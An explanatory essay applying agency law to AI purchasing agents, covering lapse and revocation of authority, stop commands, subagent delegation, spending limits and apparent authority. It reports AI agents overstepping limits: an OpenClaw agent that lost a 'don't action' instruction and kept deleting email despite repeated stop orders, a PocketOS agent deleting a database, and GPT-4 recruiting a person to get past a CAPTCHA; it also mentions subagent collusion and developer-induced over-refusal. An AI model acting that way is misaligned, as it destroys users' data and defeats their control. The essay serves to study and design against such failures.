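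Open refusal can partly replace resignation, because it tells the principal that the agent will not do the work and leaves the principal free to find someone else. But the agent loses nothing by refusing, so refusal is weaker evidence than resignation that the objection is serious. A developer can also make its model refuse too often, which affects thousands of users. The workshop participants recognized this difficulty and noted that developers already have to keep their models from refusing too much or too little.

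An AI agent's refusal may also not last. A human buyer who refuses to sign a false certificate will remember refusing, but an AI agent may not if the manager asks again in a new session. If the agent refuses 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it complies at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The manager could improve her odds by rewording the request or switching to another model.

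The firm can make a refusal harder to evade by keeping a record of it that later sessions can read and sending a copy to someone other than the person who gave the order. If the manager asks for the certificate, the copy could go to finance. In serious cases, the payment system could also hold the order until finance reviews it. A resignation often attracts this kind of attention on its own, because colleagues ask why the buyer left.

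However an AI agent refuses an instruction, the firm can't sue it. If the agent wrongly refuses to order the chairs and the price rises by $800, the firm can't recover the money from the software, though it could from a human buyer. It would have to claim against a company or a person, and the agent's rental terms may well exclude such a claim.

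## When authority ends during a long task

Authority can end in the middle of a task without anyone saying so. Under § 2.01 of the American Law Institute's text, authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes "at the time of taking action that has legal consequences for the principal", so each act needs its own authority. If the firm sends the chair order on 10 June and the agent pays a seller on 19 June, the agent needs good reason to believe on 19 June that the firm still wants the chairs.

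A director's private change of mind doesn't affect the agent's authority, just as a private spending limit wouldn't. Once the agent has validly placed the order, the contract stands even if the agent learns that the director has changed their mind. The firm's only option then is to have the agent cancel the order, if the seller's terms allow it.

An AI agent can also schedule its acts in advance. If it sets up an order on Monday that will go through at midnight on Friday, the act with legal consequences happens on Friday. A person or program has to check again that the firm still wants the order before it goes through.

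### How authority lapses

Actual authority can lapse, which means that it ends because circumstances have changed, without anyone withdrawing it. Under § 3.09(2), authority lapses when the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent" to the agent acting on its behalf. Sections 105 to 110 of the 1958 Restatement treat the common cases in more detail.

The simplest way for authority to end is through the passage of time. Authority given for a stated period ends with that period, and otherwise it lasts for a reasonable time. USLegal's *Duration and Termination of Agency* quotes *Beaucar v. Bristol Federal*, a 1969 Connecticut decision, on how to judge what is reasonable. The factors include the kind of act, the formality of the authorization and how likely the principal's purposes are to change. Authority to buy milk for a meeting has lapsed by the next morning,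 but authority to manage a block of flats may last for years.

Some powers of attorney hardly weaken with time because they are formal documents. The Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 18-C, §5-910. Termination of Power of Attorney or Agent's Authority* lets an agent use a power of attorney until some other event ends it, however long ago the principal signed it, unless the document provides otherwise. People sign these documents to prepare for an old age that may be decades away. Someone who asks for chairs in a chat message isn't planning that far ahead, so an AI agent that finds the chair order in a queue in October should treat it as expired.

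Authority for a single task also ends when someone completes the task. This matters for software that retries steps that seem to have failed. Suppose the seller's website freezes just after the agent clicks "pay", and the agent orders again. If the first payment went through, the firm has bought 40 chairs instead of 20. The agent should have looked for a confirmation or a card charge before ordering again.

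The British Columbia Law Institute's *LRC21 Termination of Agencies* criticizes the province's Powers of Attorney Act for listing death, disability, bankruptcy and revocation but not the passage of time or completion of the task, which can also end an agent's authority. A firm that writes rules for switching off its AI agents could easily make the same omission.

A change in value can also end an agent's authority. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Implied Termination* (2016) gives the example of a principal who tells an agent to buy silver, which then doubles in price overnight. The principal may well not want silver at the new price. But if the principal needed it to fill a customer's order by Friday, a careful agent might conclude that the purchase was still necessary. To judge this, the agent would need to know why the principal wanted the silver.

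An agent's authority usually ends when its subject matter is lost. Under the California Civil Code's *Article 6. Termination Of Agency* (2010), the "extinction of its subject" ends an agency for everyone who has notice of it. If a flood destroys the conference table that the firm told its agent to sell, the agent has nothing left to sell. USLegal adds an exception for things that are easy to replace. If the 20 chairs the agent has chosen burn in the seller's warehouse, the firm still needs chairs, and the agent can buy the same model elsewhere.

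### *Williams v. Paine* and the Civil War

A dramatic event doesn't necessarily change what the principal wants. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Williams v. Paine* (1898), the event was the American Civil War. In 1859, Mary Ransom and her husband, an army lieutenant, signed a power of attorney in Pennsylvania that let her brother, George Huntt, sell her share of some vacant land in Washington. When the war broke out, her husband resigned his commission and joined the Confederate army, where he became a general. Mary went south with him, while her brother stayed in the Union army.

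The land was still vacant in 1864, and the family was still paying tax on it. Huntt used the five-year-old document to sell Mary's share to the man who already owned the other half of the land. Mary's sister passed the money on to her or spent it for her with her approval. After both parents died, the Ransoms' children sued to recover the share. By then the buyer's family had built 22 houses on the land, which was worth about $250,000.

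The children argued that the war had revoked the power of attorney, and they lost. Chest of Books' *Sec 2747 Agency Interests Of State As Affecting Continuance* reprints the passage in which the Court held that war does not automatically end every agency, because the answer "depends upon the circumstances". The couple had wanted to sell an idle and heavily taxed piece of land in 1859, and they had even more reason to sell it in 1864.

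The Court also thought it unfair for the heirs to undo a sale after Mary had received the money. This would have counted against them even if the war had ended Huntt's authority.

### When circumstances change back

The textbook's example of silver describes the agency as "terminated or suspended", and "suspended" implies that authority can come back. If silver returns to its old price the next afternoon and the principal has said nothing, the agent can again reasonably believe that the principal wants the silver. Under § 2.01, authority depends on the agent's belief at the time of acting, so it should not matter that the same belief would have been unreasonable that morning.

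The case for reviving the agent's authority weakens as time passes. Even if the price of silver is back to what it was after three weeks, the principal may have spent the money on something else, and the agent knows little about such changes.

The agent's authority also doesn't revive if the principal has withdrawn the order. If the principal wrote "Forget the silver" on the morning the price doubled, a fall in the price doesn't cancel that message. The agent can report the new price and wait for a new order.

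### DeMott's dead horse

A change in circumstances can also widen what an instruction allows. DeMott's stable owner told the agent to buy no more horses. Suppose the owner gave that order because every stall was full, and one of the horses then dies. An agent whose job is to keep the stable stocked could reasonably read "no more" as a limit on the total number of horses, and buy one to fill the empty stall.

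If the owner gave the order because money was short, the death has made matters worse, and the agent should buy nothing. The agent therefore needs evidence of the owner's reason before it can rely on the change. It also needs authority from another source to buy horses, because the end of a ban does not itself authorize a purchase.

An AI agent should be slower to accept that a change in circumstances has widened its authority than that one has narrowed it. An agent that stops unnecessarily can usually resume the next day, though the delay may be harmful, whereas one that wrongly decides a ban has expired may do what the firm was trying to prevent. A model can also easily think of a reason why a ban no longer applies. If the owner is within reach, the agent should explain what has changed and ask whether the ban still holds.

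Small changes of this kind are often safe. If the firm told its agent not to use express delivery "because of the cost", and a seller now includes express delivery at no charge, the agent can accept it because the firm's stated reason no longer applies.

### The chair order over ten days

Suppose the firm sends the chair order on 10 June, and the agent spends ten days comparing products and waiting for quotes. Any one of three events could interrupt this work before the agent has bought anything.

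On day 3, the firm emails all its staff that it will give up the office at the end of August and that everyone will then work from home. The agent's authority to buy the chairs ends when the email reaches it. Few firms would spend $5,800 on furniture for two months' use, so the agent can no longer reasonably believe that this firm wants to. The firm might want to send the chairs to people's homes, but the agent can't assume so and should stop and ask before ordering them.

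Suppose a seller is holding chairs for the agent without charge, and the hold becomes a binding order at 5 p.m. The agent may release the hold, because the email that ended its authority to buy is also good evidence that the firm would want the chairs released.

The result would be different if the firm were moving to a larger office across the street. It would still need chairs, and the agent would only have to ask where to send them. If the director announced the closure at a staff lunch and no message about it reached the agent, the agent would still have authority, because it would be acting reasonably on all the information it had been given.

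On day 6, prices fall by half, and the chairs now cost $2,900 instead of $5,800. The agent still has authority to buy them, because the firm has even less reason to object. But the agent should look into why prices fell before it pays. If the seller is closing down, it may never deliver the chairs, and its warranty would be worth little.

The lower prices also bring much better chairs under the $6,000 ceiling, and the order's wording still allows the agent to buy them. But the firm set the ceiling when $6,000 bought 20 ordinary chairs, and it might prefer to save the $2,900. The agent can offer the firm both choices in one message.

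On day 8, a strike closes the port and every seller moves its earliest delivery date to 8 July. This narrows the agent's authority. It may still collect quotes and hold chairs without charge, but it may not order chairs for delivery in July, because the firm asked for delivery by 30 June. The firm might well prefer late chairs to no chairs. It might also have a reason for the date that the agent doesn't know, such as 20 new employees who start on 1 July.

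A useful message would give the new date and the alternatives: wait until 8 July, rent chairs for a week, or buy used ones. If another customer cancels on day 9 and a seller can deliver on 29 June after all, the agent may go ahead with that order if the firm hasn't answered yet. If the manager has already replied "We'll rent", the agent needs a new instruction.

### Revocation

Revocation is the principal's withdrawal of an agent's actual authority. Under Section 3.10(1), the principal can do this at any time, "notwithstanding any agreement" between the two, by telling the agent. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

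The firm can end an agent's authority even when doing so breaks a contract. If it has promised a procurement company a year's work and ends the arrangement in the third month, the company may be able to claim damages, but it can't keep buying furniture for the firm to earn its fees.

A principal can revoke an agent's authority without using any special words. USLegal notes that express notice may be unnecessary if the agent has reason to know the facts that amount to a revocation. If the purchasing agent finds an email in which the office manager gives the chair order to another buyer, it should not wait for a formal dismissal.

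Notice also protects an agent that acts after a cancellation is sent but before it arrives. If the manager posts a cancellation letter on Monday and her human buyer orders the chairs on Tuesday, before it arrives, he still had authority when he ordered. With software, it is harder to say when notice takes effect. A message might reach the agent's inbox at 2:00, but the program might not read it until 2:20, after it has paid. Notice includes having been properly told, so a message sent through the firm's usual channel for instructions should count from the moment it arrives. A human buyer needs some time to open his post, but a reviewer need not allow twenty minutes to a program that can read a message in a fraction of a second.

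The seller may not know that the firm has cancelled anything. Whether the seller can still hold the firm to a contract depends on apparent authority, which a later section covers.

### Death and incapacity

An agent's authority normally comes from a living person who can take it back. Under § 3.07(2), an individual principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of the death.

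The older, harsher rule ended an agent's authority at the moment the principal died, even if the agent could not have known. It would make an agent answerable for an order placed an hour after the principal died in another city, though it has some logic, because a dead person can't want anything. Chest of Books' *Sec 279 Termination Of Agent's Authority* cites decisions from Missouri, Nebraska, Ohio and Pennsylvania that moved away from this rule, as well as an English statute of 1882.

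Under § 3.07(4), an agent's authority ends when the company it acts for ceases to exist or starts a process that will lead to that, unless other law provides otherwise. This subsection does not require the agent to have notice. A firm that is closing down should therefore switch off its AI agents as one of its first steps, rather than rely on them to find out.

Loss of mental capacity is less clear-cut than death. Under the 1958 Restatement, an event that deprived the principal of capacity ended or suspended the agent's authority. According to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, this rule gave courts little help when no judge had declared the principal incompetent. Under the clearer rule in section 3.08(1) of the current edition, the authority ends only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack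 capacity. A written document can let the authority continue after the principal loses capacity, or take effect at that point, which is why people sign lasting powers of attorney.

An AI agent is badly placed to apply these rules because it can miss signs that a human assistant would notice, such as the boss not coming in for a week. Suppose the self-employed designer who rents a shopping agent tells it to reorder fabric every month, and then she dies. The software will keep buying fabric for as long as her card works. Each purchase may even be authorized, because the software has no notice of her death.

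The agent would avoid most of this if it stopped making new purchases once the designer had gone 45 days without opening a message or approving anything. She could also name someone for the agent to contact if that happens or if her messages become confused. The agent can hold a large and unusual payment while that person looks into it, but it should not try to diagnose her, and a few strange messages are not notice of permanent incapacity.

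### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Because a principal can always revoke an agent's authority, people sometimes look for a way to stop their later selves from doing so. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it, and in middle age he does ask.

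Parfit used the story to ask whether the older man is still, in the relevant sense, the person to whom the wife made her promise. Agency law has a simpler rule. If she were only his legal agent, the older man could withdraw her authority under § 3.10(1), whatever the two had agreed when he was young.

The law recognizes a few powers that their creator can't revoke. Under § 3.12, a person may give a power as security, to protect someone's title to property or to guarantee the performance of a duty. The holder uses such a power for its own benefit or a third person's, not the giver's. For example, a lender may have the right to sell a borrower's shares after a default. If the nobleman had sold the land to the peasants and taken their money, he could have given his wife an irrevocable power to sign the deeds. A wish to be generous creates no duty to anyone, so it probably could not support an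 irrevocable power.

There is a good argument for following the younger man's instructions, because he foresaw exactly how he would change and thought the change would be a corruption. Someone who hands over the car keys before a party is in a similar position. But an agent that could choose between two versions of its principal would have a great deal of power over both. The older man might also have learned, for instance, that the land could not support the people he meant to give it to.

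An AI agent should therefore normally follow the later instruction. If the finance director writes "Hold us to $6,000, whatever we say later" and then raises the limit to $7,000 herself, the agent can remind her of the earlier message, but it should accept the new figure. A firm that wants a stronger commitment can require a second person's consent, as the nobleman's document does. For example, it can set its payment system to require approval from both the finance director and the managing director above $6,000.

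### How an AI agent loses track

All these rules depend on what information has reached the agent, and an AI agent misses much of what people in an office learn by accident, such as news about the lease from a colleague in the lift. It may also rely on information that has since changed. If it reads a price list on day 1 and doesn't open it again, it will still be using the day 1 prices on day 9.

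An AI agent can also lose an instruction it once had. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* describes how OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, handles this limit. When a conversation grows long, the software compresses its older parts into a summary, a process called compaction. The model then works from the summary instead of the original messages.

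A summary has to leave most things out. A condition given at the start of a task, such as "ask before you buy", may be only four words among a hundred thousand. If the summary omits it, the model can't tell from the remaining text that anything is missing.

When Huang and colleagues left the limits out of a task, their agents hardly ever kept within them. An agent is in almost the same position when compaction drops a limit from its summary, though the researchers did not test this.

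An agent that loses an instruction is in a different legal position from Huang and colleagues' agents, because it had notice of the instruction, while theirs never received the missing limits. A human buyer who forgets that the firm told him to ask first doesn't gain authority to buy without asking. A reviewer should judge an AI agent by everything the firm properly told it during the task, including anything its own software later deleted. The firm can't know what the summary contains, and can't be expected to repeat each instruction in case it has been lost.

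### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was working on her email. She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". In her explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), she said this had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

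Her screenshots show that at 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop and do nothing, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she reportedly had to shut the agent down from the Mac mini running it.

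The accounts differ on the damage. The AI Incident Database records an attempt to delete emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted a large part of the inbox. Both rely on Yue's own description, and her explanation of the cause is partly a guess. When someone suggested that the agent might have had other instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had removed all such instructions she could find but might have missed one.

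The agent had no authority to delete anything, whichever explanation is right. Yue had authorized it to make suggestions and reserved the decision for herself. That restriction would last until she gave her approval, and she never did. A stray instruction to be proactive would not have lifted it, because a general remark about working style doesn't override a specific ban on acting.

Her later messages removed any remaining doubt. She forbade the deletions when she wrote "Do not do that," and with her message at 6:02 she withdrew the agent's authority to do anything. Both instructions took effect when the agent had notice of them. The software may have held her messages back until it finished its current work, which would be a fault in the program surrounding the model. Or the model may have read them and carried on, which would be a failure of the model and need a different repair. In either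 case, Yue was entitled to expect that typing "stop" would work.

### Checks during a long task

The most reliable way to avoid losing an instruction is to store it outside the conversation. The firm's software can save the order and its limits, word for word, in a task record and give the model that record again after each compaction. The mail system could also have blocked every deletion from Yue's inbox until she approved it, which would have worked even if the model had lost all its instructions.

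An expiry date helps an agent avoid acting on an order that is too old. The rewritten chair order expires on 20 June, so an agent that restarts on 2 July can see that it needs a new instruction. Before the order expires, certain events should make the agent reconsider whether the firm still wants the chairs.

| Event | What the agent should check |
|---|---|
| It resumes work after a pause | Today's date, the expiry date and any new messages from the firm |
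| The software condenses the conversation | The original order and every limit, in the task record |
| A price or delivery date changes sharply | Whether the purchase still fits the order, and why the change happened |
| The firm sends a notice about its offices, staff or budget | Whether the firm still needs 20 chairs in the same place |
| The next step is a payment, a deletion or another act that it can't undo | The firm's latest messages, and the current price and terms |

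Most of these checks take almost no effort, because the agent only has to reread something. Asking the manager takes up the manager's time, so the agent can use the earlier calculation to decide when to ask. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the firm's wishes change in a way that leaves no trace in the agent's records. Returning the chairs would cost $900, and a question takes $20 worth of the manager's time. After one day, the expected loss from going ahead is $9, so the agent should order without asking. After ten days, the chance of a change is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and the expected loss is about $86. With these invented figures, asking is worthwhile from the third day.

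An agent should make its last check immediately before it acts. If it reads its messages at 9 a.m. and pays at 4 p.m., it is relying on information that is seven hours old. Reading them again just before it pays cuts the gap to a few seconds.

Besides checking that the task is still wanted, the agent has to check the action it is about to take. An agent clearing out old files might confirm on Thursday that the firm still wants them gone, then delete a folder that an employee started using again on Wednesday. Before deleting each folder, it should check when the folder was last changed.

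### Stop commands

A stop command revokes the agent's authority and has to work within seconds. The program that runs the agent's tools should therefore act on it without first passing it to the model to interpret, since a model that has misinterpreted its task may also misinterpret the command.

The program also has to check for the command often enough. If it checks for new messages only after each batch of 500 deletions, and the user writes "stop" after the tenth deletion, she will lose another 490 emails. Checking before every deletion would limit the further loss to one email.

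Even an immediate stop can't protect against a single fast, destructive act. Yue had about three minutes to type her messages, and they failed. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds, before anyone could have noticed. Destructive acts that fast need approval beforehand.

Stopping an agent must also stop everything it has started. The purchasing agent might have left a program running that watches a seller's prices and buys chairs when the price falls below $250 each. Closing the chat window would not affect that program. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *By Operation of Law* (2016), in agency law an agent's death also ends the authority of the subagents that agent appointed, unless the principal has expressly agreed that they should continue. By analogy, every process should stop with the agent that started it unless the firm has chosen to keep it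 running. The software needs a list of those processes, and withdrawing their access to the firm's accounts will block purchases by any that are missing from the list.

In strict law, only the principal or someone it has designated can revoke the agent's authority. A firm may still want any employee to be able to stop the agent, just as anyone on a factory floor can press the emergency button, because the person who notices a problem may be an intern. An unnecessary stop usually just delays the work, so the firm can let all staff stop the agent but restrict who can restart it. It should not give either power to outsiders, because a seller could then use a line on a web page to stop the agent whenever the agent was about to buy from a competitor.

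After being told to stop, the agent should finish only the current operation, and only if interrupting it would corrupt the data. It should not tidy up, because that may mean more deletions. It can report what it has done, what it left unfinished and which orders are still open. If an unpaid order will go through at midnight, the manager needs to know before she goes home.

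## Handing part of the task to another agent

To get help with a large task, the purchasing agent might start three copies of itself to search different sellers, or ask another company's AI agent to arrange the delivery. Agency law starts from the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that an agent may not delegate a task that a principal has delegated to it. The reason, according to course notes from Jiwaji University, is that a principal may trust an agent without trusting whoever the agent picks.

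The modern rule is less strict. Under § 3.15 of the American Law Institute's text, a subagent is a person an agent appoints to perform functions the agent has agreed to perform for the principal. The agent needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment, and is "responsible to the principal" for what the subagent does. An agent with only apparent authority still breaches its duty to the principal by making the appointment.

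The subagent is an agent of both the principal and the agent that appointed it. If their instructions conflict, the principal's should prevail, because the appointing agent's authority comes from the principal.

### When an agent may appoint a subagent

Kolt takes two situations from the official comment to § 3.15. In the first, the agent reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that the principal consents to the appointment. In the second, an emergency requires the agent to protect the principal's interests, and the agent can't reach the principal.

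The principal's consent can be implied. Section 2349 of the California Civil Code lists the only cases in which an agent may delegate, unless the principal has specifically forbidden it:

- the act is purely mechanical
- the agent can't do the act, but the subagent lawfully can
- people in that place usually delegate such acts
- the principal has specially authorized the delegation.

Courts elsewhere have explained why an agent may delegate mechanical acts. The court in *Hodkinson v. McNeal Machinery* described them as acts that need no discretion or judgment and involve no personal trust. In *Eldridge v. Holway* (1857), an Illinois court reasoned that the maxim against delegation applies only where a substitute might neglect or harm the principal's interests. A human buyer can have a clerk type the order form because it makes no difference to the firm who types it.

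The buyer should not let the clerk choose the chairs if the firm hired the buyer for his knowledge of furniture. Permission to delegate is unlikely to be implied where the principal has placed personal confidence in the agent, according to *Liability and Delegation*, legalguide.ie's guide to Irish law. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* is stricter and requires an express grant before an agent can delegate its authority.

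### Subagents and second agents

Sometimes an agent has authority to find another agent for the principal. The Indian Contract Act of 1872 gives the example of an owner who tells his solicitor to sell an estate by auction and to employ an auctioneer. The auctioneer the solicitor chooses is the owner's agent for the sale, not the solicitor's subagent. Similarly, when Sam Hogan's brother hired him to help paint the church, Sam became the church's worker and could claim compensation from it.

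An agent is responsible to the principal for a subagent's work. If it instead appoints a second agent for the principal, it should choose carefully, but it isn't normally responsible for everything that agent does afterwards.

Under section 2350 of the California Civil Code, an agent who employs another person without authority to do so becomes that person's principal, and the agent's own principal "has no connection with" that person. Apparent authority may complicate this if an outsider has relied on the appointment.

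Many of the people an agent deals with are not agents themselves. A carrier that delivers the chairs, for example, is usually just selling a service. Similarly, an AI agent does not delegate its judgment when it uses a currency converter, but it does when it asks another system to decide which chairs the firm should buy.

### Copies, outside agents and people

Kolt mentions AutoGPT, an early AI agent that could create further agents to help with a task. The rule on subagents can serve as a standard for when an AI agent should seek such help, even if software can't legally be a subagent.

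There is a good case for letting the purchasing agent start copies of itself to collect prices, since much of the work is mechanical and the copies run on the model the firm already chose. But a copy may have only the information the first agent gives it. If the first agent requests "20 chairs under $300" without mentioning that people will sit on them all day, the copy may recommend folding chairs. The first agent should pass on the purpose and every relevant limit, then check the results before using them. A reviewer should treat the copies' work as the first agent's own.

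An agent needs clearer authority to hand part of its task to another company's agent. The other agent's developer may have set it up to favour certain sellers, and it will receive information about the firm. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that a principal may not have authorized its agent to share information with those it delegates to. They doubt that an AI agent without clear instructions can tell which tasks are too sensitive to pass on. The rewritten chair order therefore requires fresh approval before the agent hands the task to another service. If such handovers become common in office purchasing, custom might eventually imply authority for routine ones, but the firm could still forbid them.

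An AI agent can also recruit people. Kolt cites an OpenAI report that researchers used GPT-4 to recruit a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep software out. Hiring a person to pass the test evades the website's restriction, so it doesn't fit California's exception for work the agent can't do itself. An agent may not use a helper to do what it has no authority to do itself. If the firm has told its purchasing agent not to place an order, the agent may not persuade an employee to place it.

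### How limits multiply

Suppose the purchasing agent starts three subagents and gives each the firm's original order, including "up to $6,000". Each subagent buys 20 suitable chairs for $5,800, so the firm now has 60 chairs and a bill for $17,400. Every subagent followed the order as worded, but the three limits together allowed them to spend up to $18,000.

The first agent made the mistake when it delegated the task. It had authority to spend $6,000 in total, so it could not authorize three subagents to spend $6,000 each. If each subagent had passed the same limit to three more agents, the nine agents at the end of the chain could have spent $54,000. In general, if every agent appoints *n* others and the chain has *d* levels below the first agent, copying a limit of *B* lets the agents at the last level spend *B* × *n*ᵈ.

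The first agent could avoid this in several ways.

| Arrangement | Most the three subagents can spend | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied limit:** each may spend $6,000 | $18,000 | The total is three times what the firm authorized. |
| **Divided limit:** each may spend $2,000 | $6,000 | One may run short while another has money left. |
| **Shared limit:** all draw on one budget of $6,000 | $6,000 | The payment system has to keep an accurate running total. |
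| **Search only:** the first agent makes the purchase | Nothing | The purchase has to wait for the first agent. |

Two subagents that share a budget might overspend it if they check the balance in the same second. Both could see $6,000 and place a $5,800 order. The payment system can prevent this by reserving the money for one order before it accepts the next, and releasing it if the order fails.

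The first agent also has to divide the number of chairs among the subagents, as it does the money. Three subagents with $2,000 each could still buy too many cheap chairs if each is told to find 20. The first agent can give all three the same delivery date and the same requirement that the chairs be new, because one subagent meeting those conditions doesn't make it harder for the others to meet them.

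The search-only arrangement is best for the chair order. The subagents can compare sellers at the same time, and one agent that has seen all the results places a single order.

### Credentials that can only be narrowed

The first agent also has to decide what access to give its subagents. If it gives them its own access token, each can do everything the token allows. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, instead proposes "privilege attenuation", in which an agent passes on only the access needed for the subtask.

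They suggest using macaroons, a type of token to which any holder can add restrictions. Suppose the purchasing agent has a token for the firm's accounting service and wants a subagent to read the supplier list:

1. The service creates the original token and signs it with a secret key.
2. The purchasing agent adds the restriction "read supplier records only". Its software combines this with the old signature to calculate a new one, and passes on the restricted token without the old signature.
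3. The subagent can add another restriction in the same way, such as "furniture suppliers only", before passing the token to a helper.
4. When the helper uses the token, the service recalculates the signatures from its secret key and checks every restriction.

The helper can't remove a restriction, because it would need the earlier signature and can't derive it from the later one. This is a close technical counterpart to the legal rule that an agent can't pass on more authority than it has, and it holds even if the helper misunderstands its instructions.

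But narrowing each token does not limit total spending. The purchasing agent could make three tokens that each permit a $6,000 purchase, and none would be broader than the original. The payment system would have to add up spending across all tokens from the same order. A token also can't show whether the firm wanted the agent to appoint anyone.

Other proposals deal more directly with that question. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats each delegation as a contractual relation that software checks while the agents work. A principal can restrict a delegation to certain conditions, require several people to approve it, or limit the length of the delegation chain. The firm could use a length limit to let its purchasing agent appoint subagents but stop those subagents from appointing others.

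*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a signed credential much like the delegation token that South and colleagues designed. In its example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 during a set period, and she can revoke the credential early.

### Google DeepMind's proposal for longer chains

Tomašev and colleagues also consider who should check the work when agent A delegates a task to B, and B passes part of it to C. A may be unable to watch C directly. In their framework, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report, and A checks both B's own work and the evidence that B checked C's. B can't avoid responsibility by blaming C.

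This agrees with § 3.15 on B's responsibility, but the framework gives A less power over C. Tomašev and colleagues base liability on the contracts between neighbouring agents, so A has a claim against B, and B has one against C. Under § 3.15, a properly appointed subagent is also the principal's agent, even if the two have no contract. The firm should keep that direct link when it uses AI agents. If every subagent writes to a log that the firm can read, the firm doesn't have to rely entirely on B's summary, which may leave out B's own mistakes.

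The framework also requires agents to divide work into pieces that someone can verify. An agent can easily check whether a subagent found the price of a chair, but not whether it chose the most comfortable one. Agency law similarly distinguishes mechanical acts from acts of judgment, but for a different reason. A principal may object to a substitute's judgment even if the result is easy to check. For example, a client who commissions a portrait from a particular artist may still feel cheated if an assistant paints it, even if the client can see at once that it was painted well.

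For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. A company would have to accept the liability on the software's behalf. For the chair order, stopping to ask is more practical.

The paper proposes a design but does not test it in a working market of agents. Tomašev and colleagues also find gaps in existing technical standards. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools, lacks rules for long chains of delegation. Google's payment mandates can cap a loss but don't check the quality of the work.

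### Speed and scale

Kolt thinks courts or legislators might be able to adapt the rule on subagents to AI agents, but he doubts this would settle everything. For instance, it is unclear whether a subagent should report only to the AI agent that created it or also to the human principal, who may know far less about the task. Subagents might also collude with one another.

Kolt's doubts about incentives and monitoring also apply to an AI agent that is responsible for its subagents. Developers could program the agent to value its own money, which would give it a reason to choose subagents carefully, but Kolt warns that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. He adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which better incentives wouldn't fix.

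Monitoring becomes harder as the number of agents grows. A human buyer might take a week to find one assistant, while software can start 200 subagents in a minute. If each subagent wrote a report that took two minutes to read, the office manager would need almost seven hours to get through them. Kolt observes that relying too heavily on human oversight defeats the purpose of using AI agents. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they could fail in the same ways, and people might trust the whole system too much.

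These problems are serious for the agent's duty to answer for its subagents, but less so for the rule that it needs authority to appoint them, because the firm can grant that authority in advance and set its limits in software. The firm might allow the agent up to ten subagents for product searches, forbid them to appoint others and give them no access to its payment system. The manager could then review one proposed purchase instead of 200 reports.

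## What outsiders may assume the agent can do

A chair seller can't see the instructions a firm gave its purchasing agent, or tell whether the agent placing an order got the task from the firm or from another agent. Apparent authority determines when the seller can hold the firm to the order anyway. The same rules apply when a customer deals with a seller's chatbot.

Under §§ 2.03 and 3.03 of the Restatement, an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority to act for the principal and that belief is traceable to the principal's manifestations. A manifestation can be a remark, like the petrol station owner's, but a principal also makes one by putting an agent in a position that customarily carries a certain authority, as DeMott explains in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine*. For example, a seller that places a chat window marked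 "Sales" beside its prices indicates to customers that they can buy through it.

The authority a customer can reasonably believe an agent has depends on the deal. A sales bot can presumably quote a price or book a delivery, but few customers would think it could make them the seller's only dealer in Ohio.

### Why the agent's own word is not enough

The leading English case is *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). Shiv Kumar Kapoor, a property developer, and a partner named Hoon formed a company to buy an estate and resell it quickly. When the resale fell through, Kapoor hired architects to seek planning permission. The architects sued the company for their fees, and it replied that Kapoor owed the money himself.

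The Court of Appeal found that Kapoor had no actual authority to hire the architects, because the board had never appointed him managing director or authorized him in any other way. But the other directors knew he was acting as managing director and let him continue. Hiring architects was normal for someone in that position, so the company had to pay them.

Lord Justice Diplock set out four conditions for holding a company to a contract that its agent had no actual authority to make. In the judgment as Tax Management India reproduces it, they are:

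1. Someone represented to the outsider that the agent had authority to make that kind of contract.
2. Whoever made the representation had actual authority to manage the company's business, either generally or in the matters the contract concerned.
3. The outsider relied on the representation in making the contract.
4. The company's constitution did not prevent it from making such a contract or from delegating the power to that agent.

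Later British legislation has removed most of the force of the fourth condition. Because of the second condition, an agent can't create apparent authority by claiming to have it. Otherwise, anyone could bind a company by claiming to act for it, and the company could do little to prevent it. A language model can easily write "I am authorized to approve this discount", but its apparent authority still depends on what the seller itself has shown its customers.

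In *East Asia Company Ltd v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo* (2019), the source of the earlier remark about agents who clothe themselves with authority, the Privy Council ruled against a buyer who had trusted the agent's word. Edwin Joenoes, one of a Bermuda company's three directors, agreed to sell its only asset, the shares in a business with rights to a geothermal site in Bali. The buyer had read the company's bye-laws and knew that the decision had to be made by the board, but it never asked to see a board resolution. The buyer's director testified that he had trusted Joenoes. The company itself had done nothing to suggest that Joenoes could make the sale alone, so the sale did not bind it.

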